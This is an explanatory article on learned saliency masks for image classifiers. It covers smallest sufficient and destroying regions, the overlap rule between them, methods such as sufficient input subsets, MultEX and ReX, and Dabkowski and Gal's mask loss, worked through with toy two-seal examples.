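# Learned Masks for Saliency: Finding Regions That Are Sufficient for a Classifier's Prediction and Whose Removal Destroys It

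## Classifiers, feature maps and masks

A saliency method shows which parts of an image matter to a classifier's prediction. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. Some saliency methods take an image and a label and search for a region that is enough by itself to keep the prediction, a region whose removal destroys it, or a region that meets both conditions.

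Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a photograph that a classifier labels "seal". A very small patch showing part of one seal's face with its whiskers is enough for the classifier to give "seal" a probability above 90%, although a person who saw only that patch would struggle to name the animal. Destroying the prediction requires hiding a much larger area that contains all the evidence for seals in the picture. Dabkowski and Gal call the patch the smallest sufficient region and the larger area the smallest destroying region.

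Accuracy alone does not show what a classifier relies on. If "polar bear" is the only class whose photographs contain snow, a classifier can label every polar bear photograph correctly by detecting only the snow.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class c, the score S_c. A function called softmax turns the scores for an image X into probabilities that add up to 1:

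f_c(X) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all classes k. Suppose there are three classes, with scores of 4 for "seal", 2 for "otter" and 1 for "beach ball". The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

f_c can rise without any new evidence for c, because its denominator depends on the other classes' scores. If the scores for "otter" and "beach ball" drop to 0 while "seal" stays at 4, the probability of "seal" rises to 0.96. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximised the raw score because an optimiser can also raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Dabkowski and Gal's method uses the probability, so in principle a region can score well by excluding an otter as well as by including a seal.

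### Feature maps and patches

A convolutional network computes its scores in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. A filter slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. The output is a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps. Some layers also halve the resolution, for example by moving the filter two steps at a time.

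A widely used network of this kind is ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It takes in an image of 224 × 224 pixels and produces feature maps at five scales:

| Scale | Size of each feature map | Number of feature maps | Pixels from one position to the next |
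|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

The main blocks of the network are scales 2 to 5. After scale 5, the network averages each 7 × 7 feature map to a single number, and a final layer combines the 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores.

Deeper layers of the network keep less spatial detail, but their feature maps respond to more specific patterns. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took an eight-layer network and collected the nine image patches that most strongly activated individual feature maps. Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Those in the fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects,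 such as keyboards, in varying poses. One fifth-layer feature map, however, responded to the grass behind objects that had little in common.

A position in a late feature map also depends on more of the image than the spacing in the table suggests. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this dependence in a network of an older design. They placed a random patch, 11 pixels on a side, at about 5,000 different places in an image and recorded where it changed a given activation. Each activation in the last convolutional stage could in theory depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but in practice the square was about 72 pixels wide. That is still a sizeable part of the picture, which limits how precisely anyone can read a location off a late feature map.

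Vision transformers, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), do not have this pyramid of scales. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which makes N = HW/P² patches. With a 224 × 224 image and 16-pixel patches, N is 196. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with information from all the others. The model computes the class scores from the final state of the classification token.

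The grid stays at 14 × 14 from the first layer to the last, so a masking method has no fine early map to combine with a coarse late one. Every patch can draw on the whole image from the first layer on, so the vector at a given position may also describe pixels elsewhere.

### Masks and edited images

A saliency map is a grid of numbers laid over the image, with larger numbers where the image matters more to the chosen class. One way to make such a map is class activation mapping, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) proposed for networks that end in average pooling. The map for class c is the sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to c. When enlarged to the size of the image, it shows how much each location contributed to the score for c.

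A mask is a saliency map that one can apply to the image as an edit. It is a grid M with a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) for each pixel. Removed pixels cannot simply be absent, because the classifier needs a complete image, so something has to stand in their place. That something is the fill, A, which may be a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy of the image (the choice matters a good deal). The edited image is

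X × M + A × (1 − M)

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. This is the masked-in image, which keeps the selected region. Swapping M and 1 − M gives the masked-out image, in which the fill replaces the selected region and everything else stays. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used masks of this type, and Dabkowski and Gal found the two seal regions with Fong and Vedaldi's search procedure.

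Take a grey-scale image of 2 × 2 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a uniform dark grey fill of 0.2:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mask M | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fill A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Masked-in image | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Masked-out image | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

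For the top right pixel, the masked-in value is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the masked-out value is also 0.6. A mask value of one half leaves half of the pixel's evidence in each edited image, so the pixel is neither fully kept nor fully removed. Intermediate values are still useful because they let an optimiser adjust the mask in small steps.

### Sensitivity and removal

A pixel can matter in two senses. One is sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. The gradient of the score measures this. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of S_c with respect to every pixel value, which takes a single backward pass, and use its magnitude as the saliency map. They describe the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

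The other meaning is how the prediction changes when the pixel's content is removed. The two meanings can differ even in the simplest classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The gradient for each pixel is then its weight. Simonyan and colleagues start from this case and take it as obvious that the size of the weight gives the pixel's importance. Fong and Vedaldi draw the opposite conclusion, because the weights are the same for every image and so a map of them cannot explain the prediction for a particular image. For example, a pixel with a weight of 5 and a value of 0 has a gradient of 5, but painting it black removes nothing because it is already black. Modeling deletion as multiplication by a mask makes the pixel's saliency its weight times its value, which here is 0.

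Each side seems right about a different question. The gradient describes what the classifier would react to, while removal describes what this particular image supplies. Explaining a prediction after the fact requires knowing what the image supplies. Fong and Vedaldi add that the problem is smaller in a neural network but remains, and that it can explain why gradient maps tend to be diffuse, with strong responses where there is nothing obvious to see.

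Removal has a difficulty of its own, which is redundancy. Return to the 2 × 2 image, and suppose that a toy classifier bases its score for "seal" on the two top pixels, a and b, as follows:

S_seal = 10 × min(1, a + b) − 7

with a score of 0 for the only other class. One bright pixel is enough, and a second adds nothing. In the original image a + b = 2, so the score is 3 and the probability of "seal" is 0.95. Now try the various tests:

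- Darken the top left pixel very slightly. The sum stays above 1 and the score does not move, so the gradient is zero. The same holds for the top right pixel.
- Replace the top left pixel with the fill. The sum is now 1.2, and the probability is still 0.95. Replacing only the top right pixel gives the same result.
- Replace both. The sum falls to 0.4, the score to −3 and the probability to 0.05.

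The first two tests assign no importance to either pixel, although the prediction depends only on these two. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same structure to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss this dependence. Only removing the two pixels together reveals it. The example also resembles the seal photograph, since either pixel alone is sufficient for the prediction and both must be removed to destroy it.

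Early removal experiments were vulnerable to this problem. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. This method works when the evidence is in one place. In an image with two seals, a square large enough to cover only one of them could leave the prediction unchanged at every position.

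Removal is nonetheless the more common principle. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods that use it and distinguish them from gradient methods, which they describe as considering infinitesimal perturbations. Handling redundancy requires choosing many pixels jointly, but there are far too many possible regions to try them all. Even a 14 × 14 grid of patches has 2¹⁹⁶ possible regions.

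### Two forerunners

In a 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues divided an image into segments and used a greedy search to remove them one at a time. At each step they removed the segment whose absence reduced the correct class's score the least, stopping when the network misclassified the image. What remained was roughly the minimum the network needed. Dabkowski and Gal describe the removal as setting patches to the mean colour, but according to the original paper, Zhou and colleagues edited the image's gradients, which are the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

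They ran the procedure on a network trained to recognise scenes, using images in which people had already outlined the objects. For bedrooms, what remained of the image included the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For art galleries, it included paintings in 81%. Nobody had taught the network to identify beds or paintings, so this was decent evidence that it recognised scenes partly by their objects. This kind of greedy search finds only a sufficient region. On the 2 × 2 image, it would discard one of the bright pixels without lowering the classifier's score and keep the other, but the result would not show that the discarded pixel could also have been sufficient.

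Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Look and Think Twice*, moved the search inside the network. After each layer's rectifier (the step that sets negative activations to zero) they inserted a gate for every activation, with a value z between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They then looked for the gate settings that maximise

S_c(X, z) − λ × Σ z

so that the class score stays high while as few gates as possible stay open. The constant λ sets the price of an open gate. With gates that are strictly open or closed the problem is computationally intractable, which is why they allowed values in between and improved all the gates at once by gradient ascent, starting with every gate open. The process took 10 to 50 iterations for each image. In a picture crowded with animals, which two standard networks had labelled "comic book", the gates could pick out the panda, the tiger or the gorilla according to the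 class that Cao and colleagues asked for.

Fong and Vedaldi object that such gates do not provide a visual explanation. Unlike a mask on the image, a pattern of closed gates deep in a network does not show which parts of the image were removed and which were kept. Inserting the gates also means altering the network. Dabkowski and Gal criticize both earlier methods as slow, since each needs a new iterative search for every image.

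## What makes a region sufficient, and what makes its removal destroy the prediction

To find the smallest sufficient region (SSR) or the smallest destroying region (SDR) in Dabkowski and Gal's sense, one has to choose a fill and decide what counts as a confident classification. Let v(R) be the probability of the chosen class when only region R is visible and the fill covers the rest, and let τ be the lowest probability that counts as confident, say 0.9. Then

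- R is sufficient if v(R) ≥ τ
- R is destroying if v(everything except R) < τ

Fong and Vedaldi describe the same two searches as games. The preservation game is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the class score at or above its original value. The deletion game is to find the smallest part whose removal makes the score fall far below that value. Fong and Vedaldi compare against the original score, while Dabkowski and Gal require a confident classification. The difference matters when the classifier is unsure about the whole image. If it gives that image a probability of 0.6 and τ is 0.9, the classification is already not confident, so the SDR is empty and there may be no sufficient region. With τ at 0.6, both searches are meaningful again. In practice, both methods replace the hard threshold with a loss function that trades the size of the region against the probability, so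 their masks only approximate an SSR or an SDR.

### Two seals

Suppose a photograph shows two seals, A covering 10% of the image and B covering 15%. A classifier gives "seal" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of them is visible and 0.02 if neither is. A second classifier requires both regions, perhaps because A is instead the head and B the body of a single animal. It gives 0.95 when both are visible and 0.02 otherwise.

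| Classifier | Region | Share of image | Probability with only this region | Probability without this region | Sufficient | Destroying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | A | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | no |
| Either is enough | B | 15% | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | no |
| Either is enough | A with B | 25% | 0.95 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| Needs both | A | 10% | 0.02 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| Needs both | B | 15% | 0.02 | 0.02 | no | yes |
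| Needs both | A with B | 25% | 0.95 | 0.02 | yes | yes |

If either of two seals, A and B, is enough for the classifier's prediction, the smallest sufficient region (SSR) is A, and the smallest destroying region (SDR) covers both seals. If A and B are instead two parts that the classifier needs together, the SSR covers both, and the SDR is A alone because removing it is enough to destroy the prediction.

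Dabkowski and Gal want to find one region that does well on both tests, because they expect it to be the most informative. In this example, that region is A and B together for both classifiers. A mask that passes both tests therefore covers all the evidence, but we have to compare the SSR with the SDR to learn whether the parts are alternatives or the classifier needs them together.

The two properties are easy to confuse. Fong and Vedaldi show masks from the deletion game, including one over the face of a Pekingese, and call the covered parts "minimally sufficient". But the deletion game shows only that the prediction collapses without the face. The face might not be sufficient on its own, like part A for the classifier that needs both parts. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, give the properties separate names, the smallest evidential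 region and the smallest susceptive region. They point out that in a photograph of two dogs, a search that rewards small masks and a preserved prediction will tend to cover just one of the dogs.

### When sufficient and destroying regions must overlap

There is a general rule behind the example. Suppose the classifier is monotone, which means that uncovering more of the original image never lowers the probability of the class. Then a region is destroying exactly when it overlaps every sufficient region. The proof has two steps:

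1. Suppose that region D misses some sufficient region S. After the removal of D, all of S is still visible, perhaps along with other pixels. The extra pixels cannot lower the probability, so it stays at τ or above, and D is not destroying.
2. Suppose that D is not destroying. Then the rest of the image still gives a probability of at least τ, which makes the rest of the image a sufficient region. D does not overlap it.

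When an image shows one seal in region A and another in region B, and the classifier needs only one of them, each region is sufficient on its own, so a destroying region must overlap both. When the classifier needs both seals, every sufficient region contains A and B, and removing either one destroys the prediction. In general, a region is destroying exactly when it overlaps every sufficient region, and sufficient exactly when it overlaps every destroying region.

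Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved a version of this rule that doesn't assume monotonicity, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s result about diagnosing faults. In their definition, a set of feature values is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Fixing one more feature preserves this guarantee, so the guarantee is monotone even if the classifier is not. Their definition requires considering every possible content for the hidden pixels, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's requires considering only the chosen fill.

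The rule can also expose a missing explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skips" for every long text, and "reads" for a short text if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, they give "short, new thread" as the only minimal sufficient set. If that were so, changing the thread alone would change the prediction. The prediction stays "reads" because the author is still known, so they missed another minimal sufficient set, "short, known author".

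With a single fill, monotonicity has to be assumed, and image classifiers violate it. For example, suppose a toy classifier has two classes, "seal" and "beach ball". A visible seal's head adds 4 to the "seal" score, visible flippers add another 4, and a visible ball gives "beach ball" a score of 6. The photograph contains all three, and τ is 0.8.

| Visible parts | Score for "seal" | Score for "beach ball" | Probability of "seal" |
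|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Flippers | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Head and ball | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Flippers and ball | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Head, flippers and ball | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |

The head alone is sufficient, but removing the flippers leaves the head and the ball, and the probability falls to 0.12. The flippers are therefore a destroying region that does not overlap the head. No pixel in this photograph lowers the score for "seal", but the rule fails because the ball raises the competing score and with it the denominator of the softmax. The head is also destroying, by the same reasoning, so the head and the flippers are each both sufficient and destroying without sharing a pixel. This could not happen with a monotone classifier. Step 2 of the proof does not use monotonicity, so half of the rule still holds: a region that overlaps every sufficient region is always destroying.

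In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46. A small set of its pixels was enough to produce the same label, but uncovering a few more (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

They also give a stricter definition that restores the overlap. A region must keep the label both on its own and in combination with any other pixels of the image. Step 1 of the proof then holds by definition. In the toy example, the head fails this requirement because of the ball, while the head and flippers together meet it. However, checking every combination is infeasible. For a region of 10 patches on a 7 × 7 grid, there are 2³⁹ ways to uncover the other patches, or about 550 billion.

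### Smallest, irreducible, or found by a greedy search

A sufficient region is the smallest if no other sufficient region covers less of the image. It is irreducible if removing any part of it makes the rest insufficient. Seal B is irreducible but not the smallest, since A is also sufficient and covers less of the image. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the smallest set "cardinally-minimal" and an irreducible one "subset-minimal".

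Most methods that look for provably sufficient features settle for an irreducible set, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). They start with all the features and delete one whenever a verification program can still certify that the rest are sufficient. The order in which they try features can heavily affect the result. In the two-seal photograph, trying to delete A first leaves B, which covers 15% of the image, while trying B first leaves A, which covers 10%.

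Finding the smallest provably sufficient set is much harder. For neural networks in general, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the problems in NP. For the simplest kind of neural additive model, however, which computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. This does not help with ordinary image classifiers, because they respond to combinations of pixels.

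When one tests sufficiency with a single fill, a greedy search may not even reach an irreducible region. Suppose the search tries to delete the head, flippers and ball from the earlier example, once each and in that order. The first two deletions fail because the ball is still visible, but the third succeeds. The search ends with both the head and the flippers, although either alone would be sufficient now that the ball is gone.

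### Sufficient Input Subsets

A single region, however small, says little about whether there are others. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, therefore look for a whole collection of sufficient regions that do not overlap, which they call sufficient input subsets. The procedure for an image is as follows:

1. Start with all pixels visible. Hide the pixel whose loss leaves the probability highest, and repeat until every pixel is hidden, recording the order.
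2. Uncover the pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches τ. The visible pixels form a subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and start again with the remaining pixels. Stop when the remaining pixels together no longer reach τ.

Step 1 continues until no pixels are left, even if the probability has already dropped below τ, because the probability can rise again as more pixels are removed. Each removed pixel is replaced with its average value across the dataset. Carter and colleagues preferred this average to zeros, which affected the predictions more.

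They prove that removing any single pixel from a subset brings the probability below τ. This is slightly weaker than irreducibility, since with a classifier that is not monotone, the probability might still be at least τ after two pixels are removed at once. They also prove that hiding all the subsets together brings the probability below τ, so the subsets together form a destroying region.

If either seal is enough, the procedure returns A and B as separate subsets, and together they are the SDR. If the classifier needs both parts, the procedure returns a single subset containing both A and B. Removing this subset destroys the prediction, but it is much larger than the SDR, which is A alone. The collection of subsets therefore distinguishes alternatives from joint requirements, but it is not a way to find the SDR.

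Finding k subsets among p pixels takes on the order of p²k runs of the classifier. The first subset takes about 300,000 runs for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, and about 1.3 billion for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses a faster variant on ImageNet, which hides pixels in batches. Carter and colleagues ran their image experiments on the handwritten digits, with τ at 0.7, and compared a convolutional network with a simpler fully connected network of similar accuracy. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly short connected strokes, while the other network's subsets had pixels spread over the whole digit. Subsets from one network were usually not sufficient for the other, which is evidence that the subsets reflect the particular classifier and not just the shape of the digit.

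### How many sufficient regions does an image have?

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted sufficient regions in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and called a set of patches sufficient if VGGNet, a convolutional network, gave the class at least 90% as much probability from those patches alone as from the full image. Their beam search kept several candidate regions at once and extended each by one patch at a time, using an existing saliency map to choose which patches to try.

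A direct search for small sufficient regions found one of 10 patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the area, in about 80% of the images. Regions of that size from Grad-CAM, a standard saliency method that weights feature maps by gradients, were sufficient in only about half of the images.

Shitole and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the number of sufficient regions per image. For the widest search with no overlap allowed, they give an average of 1.87 regions and say 2 is the most common number. But their breakdown of the same search lists exactly one region for 79% of images, two for 15%, and three or four for 3%. Even by the lower count, nearly a fifth of the images had at least two separate sufficient regions.

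To present several regions at once, Shitole and colleagues draw a structured attention graph. Each sufficient region is a starting point, and arrows lead from it to versions with one patch fewer, each labelled with the classifier's new probability. A viewer can see the alternative regions and how much each patch matters within them. In a study with 100 participants, people saw two versions of an image with different parts covered and had to predict which one the classifier would score higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports an average accuracy of 86% with the graphs and 57% without. Grad-CAM maps did not help, possibly because they drew attention to a single region.

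In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) drop the fixed grid and require that the region on its own produce the same top label as the full image. They also show that an image with n pixels can have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) irreducible regions, the number of ways to choose half the pixels. This follows from a theorem of combinatorics, because no irreducible region can contain another. A classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green image. With only 49 patches, the limit is about 63 trillion, so no method can list them all in the worst case.

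The program MultEX ranks pixels by responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest irreducible destroying region that contains it, meaning a region whose removal destroys the prediction when removing only part of it would not. Suppose an image shows two seals, A and B, and each counts as one unit. If either seal is enough for the prediction, A has a responsibility of 1/2, because B must also be removed to destroy it. If the classifier needs both seals, removing A is enough, so its responsibility is 1. Computing exact values is intractable, so MultEX estimates them. It then shows the classifier only the pixels inside a randomly placed circle, enlarges or moves the circle until the classifier gives the original label again, and trims the pixels that aren't needed to keep that label.

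Chockler and colleagues searched 3,923 ImageNet images for non-overlapping regions that each kept at least 90% of ResNet-50's original confidence. Their method, MultEX, found two or more such regions in 48% of the images, compared with 30% for Shitole and colleagues' search. When a region only had to preserve the top label, at any confidence, MultEX found two or more in 92% of the images. The number of sufficient regions in an image therefore depends largely on how strict the test is.

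Finding more than one region can uncover errors. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions overlapped the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23 each, but another lay on the player's shorts and gave 0.25. A method that returned only one region could have shown the racket, and the user could have missed the error.

The regions also vary between classifiers. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found that the size and position of minimal sufficient pixel sets differed significantly between architectures, and that the sets tended to be larger for misclassified images.

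### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler (2025) give formal definitions based on causation. They treat the classifier's label as the effect of pixels that are each on (original value) or off (fill). A sufficient explanation is an irreducible set of pixels that produces the original top label when all other pixels are off. A necessary explanation is an irreducible set that changes the label when only its pixels are off. A complete explanation does both, and no smaller part of it does both. In the two-seal example, A and B together are the complete explanation for either classifier.

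These definitions require only that the label come first, which is weaker than Dabkowski and Gal's demand for confidence. With 1,000 classes, a label can come first with very little probability. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient explanation scored only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a parameter δ and require a δ-confident explanation to reach at least δ times the original confidence. They also define a 1-complete explanation, which has exactly the original confidence (to four decimal places in practice). Adjustment pixels make up the difference. For the washbasin, the complete explanation scored about 0.76, higher than the whole photograph, and the adjustment pixels brought it back down to 0.6. Matching the original confidence required 82% of the image.

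Deciding whether a given set of pixels is a sufficient, necessary or complete explanation is co-NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Kelly and Chockler approximate the explanations with ReX, a program that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) present in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. ReX divides the image into four parts, tests every combination of covered parts, and subdivides the combinations that keep the label. It repeats this many times with different divisions, then ranks the pixels by estimated responsibility. Kelly and Chockler go down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and removing it from the original. They stop when the classifier gives the first image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives the second image that label.

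The experiments covered ResNet-50, MobileNet and Swin-T, a small vision transformer, on three collections of photographs. Sufficient explanations took up about 4% of the image on average, while 1-complete explanations took up about 53%. This gap suggests that a sufficient region accounts for the label but for little of the model's confidence in it. Computation took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and MobileNet and 16 seconds for Swin-T.

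The label a classifier predicts after a complete explanation is removed is also informative. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, removing the explanation, which centred on the muzzle, changed ResNet-50's prediction to "guenon", another monkey. The removed pixels distinguished one monkey from another, while the evidence for a monkey in general was elsewhere in the photograph. A necessary or complete explanation can therefore leave out much of what makes the object recognisable.

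*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations to audit medical classifiers. The method takes a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. It then gradually shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards the pixel values in the diseased scan's explanation until the label changes. The result shows what small change would have been enough for a diagnosis of disease.

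Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. With complete explanations, the method changed the diagnosis in 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images while staying within a set distance of the original. At small distances, this worked better than using sufficient explanations or either of two methods that generate new images with a neural network. For skin lesions, the generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed. The pixel values in complete explanations so carry evidence that works in other images as well. The results are not evidence that the edited scans look like real disease, which Kelly and colleagues did not aim for, and clinicians have yet to judge whether the edits are useful.

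### Between sufficiency and necessity

A complete explanation has to pass both tests in full. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure how far a region falls short of each and let the user decide how to weigh the two. They replace the single fill with an average. Let f(x) be the prediction for the image, f_S(x) the average prediction when region S stays fixed and the rest varies at random, and f_∅(x) the average when everything varies. With the absolute difference as the distance,

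- the sufficiency gap of S is |f(x) − f_S(x)|
- the necessity gap of S is |f_rest(x) − f_∅(x)|, where "rest" is everything outside S

They then look for a region of limited size that minimises

α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap)

with α between 0 and 1. Take the photograph in which either seal is enough. The full prediction is 0.95 and the baseline 0.02. Seal A has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 0.93, because B keeps the prediction at 0.95 after A has gone. With α = 1, A is a perfect answer. With α = 0.5 its total is 0.465, while A with B gets 0. More generally, if the weighted total is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α).

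The overlap rule has a counterpart here. Suppose S has a sufficiency gap of at most ε, even after any other pixels are added, and N has a necessity gap of at most ε. If S and N did not overlap, the pixels outside N would include all of S, so the prediction from those pixels would be within ε of both f(x) and the baseline. This is impossible if ε is less than half the distance between f(x) and the baseline, which is 0.465 for the seals, so below that threshold S and N must share some pixels.

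The necessity gap measures something different from the SDR. Bharti and colleagues computed masks for a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. The sufficient masks covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every area, as one would expect from the two-seal example. Removing a necessary mask brought the prediction to about 0.64, which was also the network's output for the average scan. The evidence had therefore gone by Bharti and colleagues' definition, but the same region would be destroying under Dabkowski and Gal's only if τ were above 0.64.

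They also checked existing saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On 20 scans, many of these methods found sufficient regions, but none found necessary ones. The comparison favours learned masks because they are optimised for the same gaps it measures. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary saliency map may not show everything the prediction depends on.

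Minimising either gap exactly is NP-hard, so Bharti and colleagues let mask values vary between 0 and 1, and either optimised a mask for each image or trained a network to produce masks. Averaging over realistic content for the hidden pixels also requires training a generative model to learn what could plausibly appear there.

They used such a model with a classifier that detects smiles. The sufficient mask covered only the mouth. When they kept the mouth and generated the rest of the face, the classifier still detected a smile. When they kept everything except the mouth, the generative model consistently filled in a smiling mouth, because the rest of the face implied one. The mouth was therefore sufficient but not necessary. The necessary mask also covered the dimples and eyes, and when they removed those too, half of the generated faces had no smile.

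## The objective function for finding a mask

Gradient descent can search for a mask only if a single number measures how good each candidate is. Dabkowski and Gal get this number by adding up four terms. For an image, a class c and a mask M, their loss is

L(M) = λ₁ × TV(M) + λ₂ × AV(M) − log f_c(masked-in image) + λ₃ × f_c(masked-out image)^λ₄

and a lower value is better. The constants λ₁ to λ₄ are set by hand. The terms work as follows:

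- TV(M) is the total variation. It takes the difference between every two neighbouring mask values, squares it and adds up the results. A smooth mask has a low total variation, and smoothness makes it harder to form a mask artifact, a pattern that changes the prediction by its own texture.
- AV(M) is the average mask value, or the fraction of the image that the mask keeps.
- The third term is the sufficiency objective. It is 0 when the classifier is certain of the class on the masked-in image, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.
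- The last term is the deletion objective. It is low when the class has a low probability on the masked-out image.

The power λ₄ is below 1, which matters once the deletion has mostly worked. An optimiser changes the probability p by changing the class score, and the slope of p with respect to that score is p(1 − p). This is close to zero when p is small, so an optimiser that minimised p itself would gain almost nothing by going from 2% to 0.1%. For p raised to the power a, the slope is a × p^a × (1 − p), which shrinks much more slowly:

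| Probability on the masked-out image | Slope for p | Slope for p^0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.038 |

At a probability of 0.001, the power makes the push about 38 times as strong. A logarithm would keep the push at nearly full strength however small p became, but the mask could then keep growing just to lower a probability that was already negligible.

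### The loss for two seals

In the earlier photograph of two seals, A covers 10% of the image and B covers 15%. The probability is 0.95 with either and 0.02 with neither. This example omits the smoothness term and uses illustrative weights of 2 for area and 5 for deletion, with a power of 0.3.

| Mask keeps | Area term | Sufficiency term | Deletion term | Total | Total without deletion term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
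| Nothing | 0.00 | 3.91 | 4.92 | 8.84 | 3.91 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.92 | 5.17 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4.92 | 5.27 | 0.35 |
| A with B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 0.55 |
| Whole image | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 3.60 | 2.05 |

The mask over both seals has the lowest objective value. A mask over seal A alone is just as sufficient, and its area term is 0.30 lower, but it leaves seal B in the masked-out image, which raises the deletion term by 3.38. Without the deletion term, the mask over A has the lower value (0.25 versus 0.55), and the search finds the smallest sufficient region.

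The sufficiency term has the same effect for a classifier that needs both regions, A and B. With all the terms, the objective is 5.66 for A alone and 2.10 for A with B, so minimizing it selects A with B, which passes both tests. Without the sufficiency term, the values would be 1.75 and 2.05, and minimizing the objective would select A, the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction.

For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal instead give weights of 10 for smoothness, 0.001 for area and 5 for deletion, with a power of 0.3. An area weight that small means the mask's size hardly affects the loss. Keeping the whole photograph rather than just the two seals would add 0.00075 to the loss, and a rise in the class probability from 0.95 to 0.951 would more than offset that.

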